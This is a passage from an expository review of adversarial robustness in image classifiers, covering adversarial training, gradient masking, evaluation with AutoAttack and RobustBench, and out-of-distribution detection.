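Adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits. A maxout network's error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted without adversarial training and got 1.14% wrong. Five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782%, four of them ending at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. This average was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although it was not significantly different from the 0.79% of an earlier method.

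The effect on altered digits was much larger. At a budget of 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so users could not have relied on low confidence to warn them of errors.

Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. A network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε misclassified 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a noisy image is rarely much harder to classify than a clean one. Adversarial training instead selects the few altered images that are hard to classify.

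### How one-step training can fool itself

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced half of each batch with images altered by a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. They drew the budget at random for each image, because networks trained at a single budget became robust only at that budget.

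Adversarial training raised accuracy under this one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at a budget of 16/255, while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. But it gave almost no protection when the attacker took many small steps towards the least likely class instead of one large step. The adversarially trained network's accuracy was then 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary network.

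Kurakin and colleagues also noticed that networks trained and tested on FGSM examples did better on the altered images than on the clean ones. They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains information about that label, which a network can learn to use. In Goodfellow's 2014 classifier, they found 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test digits, too few for anyone to have noticed at the time. They recommended testing with one-step attacks that do not use the correct label.

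*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack never sees the correct label, so withholding the label may not be enough to prevent it. The paper suggests this happens because one-step training can turn the gradient slightly the wrong way, so that the attacker's step lowers the loss.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) gave a more general explanation. A network can achieve a low loss on FGSM examples either by resisting every perturbation within the budget or by having a misleading gradient at each training image, so that FGSM finds only weak perturbations. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking, and the training loss can't distinguish it from the first.

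Tramèr and colleagues found clear signs of gradient masking in the ImageNet network. The one-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could find on an ordinary version of the network, but 7% on the adversarially trained version. The gradient's average length had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished. Instead, the loss curved so sharply next to each image that its slope there gave little information about the rest of the permitted range.

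They tested this by moving each image half the budget in a random direction before applying the one-step attack. The trained network's error rose to 64.8%, from 26.6% under the one-step attack alone. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step produced an error of 58.3%, so near the original image, a random step helped the attack more than a gradient step did. Perturbations computed on a different, undefended network also caused more errors (36.3%) than the direct one-step attack. The 2014 digit network had shown the same problem to a lesser degree, with an error of 19.6% on examples computed on another network and 17.9% on examples computed on itself.

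Masking can develop during training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network for which FGSM was at first nearly as damaging as an iterative attack. Later in training, the difference in damage between the two attacks grew large.

Ensemble adversarial training, the fix that Tramèr and colleagues proposed, takes some of the perturbed images from other, already trained networks. Because these perturbations do not depend on the parameters of the network being trained, that network cannot weaken them. For one large ImageNet model, the worst error across 20 attacks transferred from other networks fell from 34.5% under ordinary one-step adversarial training to 27.0%. The model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition, where attackers could not see the defences. It remained about as vulnerable as before to white-box attacks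 that took several steps or began with a random step.

### The min-max problem and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the goal of adversarial training as a nested optimisation problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ within the budget of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss on each image, and the outer problem is to find parameters that keep that loss low. Unlike the 2014 objective, this one has no separate term for clean images. If the maximum loss on an image is low enough, no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

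The difficulty is that nobody knows how to find the inner maximum reliably in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, which works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its nearest edge.
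4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π standing for the return to the permitted range:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x_t) )

For CIFAR-10, they let each pixel value change by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and used seven steps of size 2 during training. A pixel with an original value of 100 must therefore stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the loss rises with brightness. The first step takes it to 107, and the second takes it to 109, which PGD cuts back to 108. If the slope has reversed by then, the third step takes it down to 106. FGSM cannot make this correction because it computes the slope only once.

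After PGD finishes, the program makes an ordinary training update on the altered image. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the most damaging input gives a downhill direction for the whole nested problem. The theorem's conditions don't strictly hold, because ReLU networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on altered images still fell steadily during training.

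To test PGD's strength as an attack, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended in widely separated places but at almost the same loss, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment can't exclude rare points with a much higher loss, so robustness scores measured with PGD are still estimates rather than guarantees.

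Network size strongly affected whether adversarial training worked. A robust network has to separate the whole box of permitted changes around each training point, which can take a more complex boundary than separating the points alone. Small networks that could learn the digits with ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD.

With a larger network and a perturbation budget of 0.3, adversarial training gave 98.8% accuracy on clean digit images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with a budget of 8/255, it gave 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same network trained normally reached 95.2% on clean images. The CIFAR-10 result is more informative because rounding every pixel to black or white makes a digit classifier about as robust without adversarial training, as Tramèr and colleagues point out.

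### Adaptive attacks and broken defences

Training against PGD with ten steps, the usual number on CIFAR-10, takes about nine times as much compute per update as normal training. Many researchers looked for faster or stronger defences, but most of their proposals failed when tested properly.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences worked by making gradients useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works.

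Some of the defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no useful gradient, such as compression. The attackers ran this step normally but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when they computed the gradient. Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of one such defence had dismissed a similar attack as computationally impossible, but the averaging attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

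Goodfellow had co-written the paper on thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. It was meant to break the linearity that Goodfellow had blamed in 2014 for adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to give 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding's jumps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Mądry's adversarial training without the encoding had kept 47% accuracy under their attacks, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had then trained against a weaker attack.

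Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to zero. This challenges the linear explanation, because the network stayed vulnerable even though the encoding removed exact linearity. One possible reply is that a step function with small steps still approximates a straight line.

Goodfellow also co-wrote *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin. Logits are the scores a network converts into probabilities. The defence penalises differences between the logits for a clean image and those for its altered copy. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 16/255, against 1.5% for Mądry's method, when the attacker targeted a particular wrong label.

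Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started with the evaluation code that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the attack produced the intended wrong label 98.6% of the time. The defence had made the loss surface bumpier, which slowed the attack without stopping it. Kannan and colleagues accepted the finding but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released, so those figures remain unconfirmed.

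Some symptoms of masking are easy to check for. A white-box attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a black-box one, and an attack with many steps at least as much as one with a single step. Thermometer encoding failed such a check in its own paper, where adversarial examples made on another model lowered accuracy to 67% but the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. A large enough budget should also defeat any model. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, even though changing each pixel by up to 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey.

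Mądry's method passed these checks, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level. But passing them does not prove that a model is robust, because an attack that no one has tried could still succeed.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of these failures happened because researchers tested their own defences with badly chosen attack settings. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss function. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The last, Square Attack, searches at random using only the model's outputs, so masked gradients do not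 affect it.

An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. This matters because two attacks with the same success rate may fool different images. If each leaves 60% accuracy, the two together could leave as little as 20%.

Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by over ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy figure for each model, which accounts for attacks that outperform AutoAttack.

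Testing against a fixed set of attacks cannot replace testing against an adaptive attack, because researchers can end up designing defences that happen to withstand AutoAttack's four attacks. Talluri cites a later attack that was more effective than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defended models. Gradient masking is also not confined to one-step training. Talluri cites evidence that it occurs under some settings in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust performance.

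### Clean and robust accuracy in 2026

Early papers suggested that networks could be made robust with little or no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on digits in 2014 and lowered it by less than one point on ImageNet in 2016. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset and hurts one that underfits a large dataset. But their ImageNet model gained almost no resistance to iterative attacks, so its small loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how much a robust model would lose.

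*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss in clean accuracy for 186 models on RobustBench by comparing them with ordinary models. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories. The accuracy gaps are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
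| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, max norm | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, max norm | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet | 4/255, max norm | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the catalogue has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.94% on clean images, about 13 points below the best ordinary model. The newest models in the catalogue date from 2024, so better ones may exist now.

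The last column of the table better shows how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models often have a superior design. It is only approximate. For about half the models, nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. Many robust models also train on extra or artificial images, which should raise their clean accuracy, so the comparison may understate the drop.

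The features account from the previous section predicts this kind of loss of accuracy, because a network that learns to ignore non-robust features discards information that helps it classify clean photographs. Engineers can recover part of the loss by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, a hybrid of this type, trails the best ordinary model by 4.27 points, the smallest gap among the 98 CIFAR-10 models tested under the max norm.

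### Other budgets and other norms

A leaderboard score gives a model's robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring the whole curve of accuracy against budget. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. Suppose the smallest perturbations for five images are 2, 5, 7, 9 and 12 on the 0-to-255 scale. Robust accuracy is then 80% at a budget of 4 and 40% at a budget of 8, and one run of the attack gives both figures.

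The perturbation budget affects which defence looks best. When Scionis and colleagues varied it, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the Euclidean ranking, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places under the max norm. A buyer who expects larger or smaller attacks than the benchmark uses could easily choose the wrong model.

They also combined several minimum-norm attacks and tested the combination on 13 models that they had not used to design it. At the largest computing budget, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 models under the Euclidean norm and 10 under the max norm. The max-norm margins were small, as both methods scored above 98% on every model, where 100% means matching the best perturbations that any attack in the pool found. The measure also favours the new method somewhat, because its attacks come from that pool. AutoAttack therefore still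 looks adequate for the standard max-norm test, and the stronger objection is to reporting a single budget.

Robustness under one norm may not carry over to another. The digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white is unaffected by adding or subtracting 0.3 at every pixel of a pure black-and-white image, because no pixel crosses the halfway point. That change has a Euclidean size of 0.3 × √784, or 8.4. Yet an attacker with a Euclidean budget only slightly above 0.5 × √25, or 2.5, can push any 25 pixels across the halfway point, and 25 well-chosen pixels can add or erase a stroke and fool the classifier.

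Networks that learn their robustness have a similar weakness. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on max-norm examples gives limited protection under other distance measures. RobustBench does not test sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount, as a sticker does. Talluri tested leading models on several kinds of perturbation and reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. He also describes a benchmark that combined nine types of attack with 20 strengths. Against the worst combination, the models did worse than random guessing. The test is severe because one weakness among 180 combinations decides the score, but a real attacker can look for that weakness.

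### Will scale solve the problem?

Larger networks and more data have produced much of the progress since 2017. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula to the results:

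loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D become. The values of B and E also depended on how realistic the artificial images were.

They used the formula to divide computing power between model size and data. Their best model, trained on 300 million artificial images, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 71% for the previous record. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited realistic data. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best model needed. An extrapolation that long is uncertain, but it suggests that human-level robustness will require better methods as well as more computing power. The later 75.28% model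 in Bunzel's catalogue improved on their record by little more than one point.

The predicted ceiling may partly reflect a fault in the test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels, so people would also score about 90%. One altered image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them, but the benchmark still counts any other answer as a mistake. This is the problem with copied labels described earlier. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend attacks that produce only images whose original labels still apply.

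Human accuracy is not directly comparable with the network's. The attacker used the network's parameters to design each image to fool it, whereas the people saw images designed to fool something other than people. Nobody can run PGD on a person, so human accuracy under an equally well-informed attack is unknown and could be well below 90%.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric reason why progress is slow. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until a network was at least 90% confident that the image showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions. Real photographs of a single category varied in only about ten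 by the same measure. If the region that a network labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction, any photograph of a dog is probably close to it.

Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, as this account predicts. Even in the most robust networks, the number of dimensions remained far from that of photographs.

However, the correlation between dimension and robustness may be another way of measuring the vulnerability rather than an explanation of it. The random noise at the start already varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a network needs only a slight change to become confident, the finished images will keep almost all of that variety. The dimension count will then mostly measure how small a change the network needs. The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because people would still recognise a cat after a slight change to any pixel,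 so the set of images that people call cats extends in every direction too.

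## Inputs unlike the training data

Adversarial training protects a classifier within a small distance of its training images. Many of the unusual inputs that a deployed model receives are much farther away. Halving the contrast of a photograph moves a white pixel from 1 to 0.75, a change about eight times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, and a picture of a shoe is far from anything in a digit classifier's training set. So there is little reason to assume that adversarial training will help with unusual inputs that aren't attacks.

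The right response to an unfamiliar input depends on whether one of the model's labels fits it. A foggy photograph of a truck still shows a truck, and a classifier should label it as one. A shoe has no correct label among the ten digits, so the best a digit classifier can do is report low confidence, which lets a person or another program set the input aside. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the other. For example, a model whose confidence fell at every unfamiliar texture would handle the shoe well but the truck badly.

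### Rubbish-class inputs

In an appendix to their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues studied "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories. They drew 10,000 arrays of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, fed them to digit classifiers, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

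A maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the arrays, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The softmax output was part of the cause, because it forces the ten probabilities to add up to 1. Replacing it with ten separate yes-or-no outputs, which let the network reject every digit, reduced the error rate to 68%. A linear softmax classifier also made the error on 59.8% of the arrays, so depth was not the cause.

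The noise was an extreme test, because about two-thirds of its pixel values fall outside the range from 0 to 1 and no image file could contain it. But Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was nearly as confident about real photographs, so valid images can cause the problem too.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that an attacker could choose the label. On CIFAR-10, a single gradient step made the network classify random noise as a chosen class 75.3% of the time on average. The success rate was lowest for airplanes, at 24.7%, but an attacker who failed could try again with new noise. Anh Nguyen and colleagues had recently made similar "fooling images" by simulated evolution over tens of thousands of generations, which now seemed unnecessary, at least for small images.

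A maxout network trained on the noise learned to make no errors on it, but it made errors again on inputs one FGSM step away. It had learned to reject one kind of noise, which is much easier than learning to reject everything that isn't a digit. Training on the noise did not reduce the network's accuracy on real digits, but it did not significantly improve it either, whereas adversarial training had.

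### Radial basis function networks

One classifier in the appendix made no errors on the noise at all. It was a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond to distance from a stored centre μ:

output = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

With β = 0.1, the output is 0.90 at a distance of 1 from the centre, 0.08 at a distance of 5 and 0.00005 at a distance of 10. A linear unit's score, by contrast, keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

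FGSM at a budget of 0.25 still made the RBF network misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. A user who rejected every answer below 10% confidence would therefore have caught at least 88% of the mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples in this sense. The experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because it used a one-step attack on a model whose output is nearly flat in most places, and a stronger attack might have found confident mistakes.

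RBF networks generalise poorly, so engineers did not adopt them. If someone writes a 3 slightly to the left, many pixels change, the distance from the stored centre grows and the unit stops responding. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to combine the selective response of these units with the flexibility of deep networks by building several deeper models with quadratic units. Every version selective enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training set.

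Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU classifier usually becomes extremely confident when an input is scaled up far enough. A ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, so an input multiplied by an increasing number α eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, each class's score changes linearly with α. Unless the top classes' scores have the same slope, one score's lead over the rest grows without limit, and the probability of that class approaches 1.

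Suppose two classes have scores 0.3α and 0.2α. At α = 10 the gap is 1 and the leading class has a probability of 0.73. At α = 100 the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995. Engineers often soften overconfident outputs by dividing every score by a constant, called a temperature, but the network still reaches the same confidence at a larger α. With a temperature of 10, the probability is 0.99995 at α = 1,000.

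For an RBF network with K classes and a centre at each training point, Hein and colleagues proved the opposite. Every class probability lies within a tolerance t of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kt) )

Here γ sets how quickly each unit's response falls off, and A measures how much the network's coefficients differ between classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability stays between 9% and 11% at a distance of 2.64 or more.

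The ReLU theorem relies on scaling inputs up without limit, so it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1. It rules out a general guarantee of low confidence for ordinary ReLU networks, but does not settle whether training can keep confidence low within that pixel range.

### Outlier exposure

One direct approach is to show the network unfamiliar inputs during training and train it to make uncertain predictions on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) did this with large collections of real images and text in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The "outliers" here are out-of-distribution inputs that engineers add on purpose, rather than bad training points. The network is trained to spread its probability evenly over all classes for these inputs.

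For a labelled image x with correct class y, and an added outlier x′, the loss is

−log p_y(x) + λ · [ −(1/K) · (log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. The term in square brackets is smallest when all K classes receive equal probability. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30, and it rises to 4.15 if the network gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that accuracy on ordinary inputs would hardly change.

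They briefly continued training existing classifiers with this loss, then flagged images that the classifiers labeled with low confidence. The test outliers came from datasets the networks had not seen. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the original CIFAR-10 classifier also flagged 34.9% of ordinary images, and outlier exposure cut this to 9.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, false alarms fell from 66.3% to 14.0%. CIFAR-100 improved less, from 62.7% to 38.5%.

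A false-alarm rate of 9.5% is a bigger problem when outliers are rarer. The tests used one outlier for every five ordinary images. At that ratio, the improved CIFAR-10 classifier would catch 95 of the 100 outliers in a batch of 600 and raise about 48 false alarms. If only one input in 1,000 were an outlier, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each outlier it caught.

Most of the training and test outliers were natural photographs, which makes it hard to tell whether the method works when the two differ. The best evidence that it does comes from a classifier of house numbers. After exposure to natural images, it could also detect emojis and letters from street signs. However, it was already a good detector, with a false-alarm rate of 6.3% before outlier exposure and 0.1% after.

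A model that has learned what normal data look like can still fail to recognize outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a leading generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs could assign higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to the photographs themselves. Outlier exposure, which also trains the model on examples of outliers, reduced this problem.

The choice of outliers affects what a classifier learns to detect. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. Goodfellow's maxout network had a similar weakness in 2014.

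### Low confidence in a whole neighbourhood

Hein and colleagues, working at the same time, trained on noise but added an attacker. They began with a method much like outlier exposure, which penalises the network's highest class probability on noise images. The resulting networks were still highly confident about slightly altered noise. So Hein and colleagues replaced each noise image z with the most confidently classified image in its neighbourhood:

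training loss = average loss(x, y) + λ · average over z of [ the maximum over u within ε of z of log(highest class probability at u) ]

This is the min-max problem again, except that no class is correct, so the attacker tries to raise the model's confidence in any class. The budget can be much larger because there is no original label to preserve. Hein and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the altered noise still did not look like anything in the training set.

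Half of the noise images came from shuffling the pixels of training images and half from drawing pixels at random. Both kinds were then blurred to create larger patches of light and dark. Noise made up half of each training batch. The attack used 40 PGD steps of 0.0075 during training, just enough to move from the centre of the permitted range to its edge, and 200 steps during testing.

The method greatly reduced the network's confidence on noise and kept its error rate on the original task about the same. It also reduced confidence on images from unrelated datasets and, in some cases, on adversarial examples made from ordinary test images. The last two results matter more because the network had not trained on either kind of input.

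Noise worked for Hein's group but failed for Hendrycks's. One likely reason is that a network can memorise the statistics of fixed noise, whereas an attacker who searches for inputs on which the network is still confident keeps changing the training examples. The blurring may have helped too. The groups also measured different things, and lower average confidence on strange images is useful for detection only if confidence on ordinary images stays higher.

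In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020), Maximilian Augustin, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein put an attacker in both terms of the training loss. One tries to cause mistakes on labelled images, and the other tries to raise the network's confidence on real outlier images. Another 2020 method, by Julian Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, calculates an upper limit on confidence for every input within a set distance of an outlier. Unlike a PGD result, this limit holds even against attacks that nobody has tried. Like all guarantees of this kind, it applies only within that distance of a particular input.

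### Does ordinary adversarial training help detection?

Most adversarially trained models are trained without outliers. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested whether adversarial training still makes models better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They compared 56 image classifiers that had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training dataset (ImageNet) but different training methods. They tried 21 detection methods with each classifier on eight sets of unfamiliar images.

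They scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. These are the averages for models trained against PGD under the max norm:

| Training budget | Accuracy on clean images | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 87.3% |
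| 2/255 | 69.1% | 83.4% |
| 4/255 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Under the Euclidean norm, very small budgets made almost no difference, and the largest reduced AUROC to 74.5%. So adversarial training on labelled images did not improve average detection at any budget in the table, and large budgets clearly made it worse.

Some of the damage probably comes from lost accuracy. Many detectors treat low confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar, but classifiers also have low confidence on ordinary images they misclassify. Across all 56 models, the simplest confidence-based detector had an AUROC of 90.7% when the ordinary images were correctly classified and 67.7% when they were misclassified. A model that makes more mistakes therefore creates more chances for this detector to confuse ordinary images with unfamiliar ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Krumpl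 and colleagues found a similar overall pattern among correctly classified images alone. They also note that adversarial training compresses the differences between class scores, which many detectors rely on.

Other training methods can also have this side effect. A modern recipe designed for high accuracy raised clean accuracy to 80.9% but lowered AUROC to 74.3%. Results also depend heavily on the detector. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, did almost equally well whether or not the model classified the ordinary images correctly. An engineer who needs adversarial robustness could reasonably choose a detector of this type and test it on the finished model.

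### Corrupted but recognisable images

Blur, snow and poor contrast change an image without changing its correct label. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes the standard benchmark for such changes, ImageNet-C, which contains 75 corruptions based on noise, blur, weather and digital distortion. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for CIFAR-10.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares many forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C. Its method trains several copies of a network on separate tasks, such as clean images, max-norm attacks and Euclidean attacks, and periodically averages the copies' parameters. With a ResNet-18 and severe corruptions, the three-task version reached 77.8% accuracy, against 75.2% for standard PGD training. With a larger network, the figures were 79.6% and 74.8%. The comparison shows that some forms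 of adversarial training handle corruptions better than others, but not whether adversarial training helps at all, because it includes no normally trained network.

The comparison with an older method, MSD, suggests that robustness to attacks is a poor guide to robustness to corruptions. A two-task version of the new method and MSD both had about 46% accuracy under AutoAttack with the max norm, and they were within a point of each other under the Euclidean norm. On corrupted images, the new method scored 77.7% and MSD 45.8%. However, the figures for MSD look doubtful. On a related benchmark, MSD's accuracy rose from 48% to almost 86% when Wang and colleagues used the larger network, while most other methods changed by only a few points. A faulty training run may be responsible.

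*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by Nic Ford, Justin Gilmer, Nicholas Carlini and Ekin Cubuk, compares adversarial training with ordinary training. Adversarial training improved average accuracy on corrupted images, and so did adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Both lowered accuracy under fog and reduced contrast. This pattern is plausible because noise consists of many small independent changes, while fog shifts large areas of the image together, and by much more than the limit set on adversarial changes.

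### Do adversarial examples follow from ordinary mistakes?

Ford and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images have a common cause. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly but misclassifies a share p of the copies made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. We can then ask how far the misclassified inputs could be from the original image.

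By a result known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, they stay farthest away if they all lie beyond a single flat boundary. Only the component of the noise that points towards this boundary can carry an image across it, and that component has standard deviation σ. So the Euclidean distance from the original image to the nearest error is at most

σ · z(p)

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability p. For p = 1%, z(p) is 2.33.

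On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5. If the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, an error lies within 0.23 of the original. If it misclassifies only one copy in a million, an error still lies within 0.48. Both distances are below the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. A network can therefore look very reliable under noise and still have adversarial examples, even if its decision boundary has no unusual bends or pockets.

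This makes adversarial examples much less mysterious, but does not make noise training an adequate defence. In the 2014 digit experiments, an FGSM step of 0.25 per pixel had a Euclidean length of 7. To have no errors within that distance, a network would need an error rate below about one in 10¹⁷² under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, ignoring the limits on pixel values. No test could measure such a rate, so it is unsurprising that training on random noise left Goodfellow's network almost as vulnerable to FGSM as before.

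Errors under noise imply a nearby adversarial example, but the inequality does not also work in reverse. An adversarial example can be nearby even when noise causes few errors, because the erroneous region could be tiny. The calculation starts from an image with a correct label, so it does not apply to the shoe.

### Misleading backgrounds

Sometimes each image resembles the training data, but the proportions of different kinds of image have changed. The Waterbirds dataset pairs most water birds with water backgrounds and most land birds with land. A classifier can do well in training by recognising the background, then fail when users photograph water birds on land. Mazda Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training can increase this reliance on the background.

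Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that training on adversarially perturbed data can either improve or reduce robustness to a change in the data distribution. They studied a linear classifier with two features. The core feature, like the bird in a photo, always agrees with the label, while the misleading feature, like the background, agrees with it only in most training examples. They trained a classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They then tested the second classifier on data where the misleading feature was unrelated to the label.

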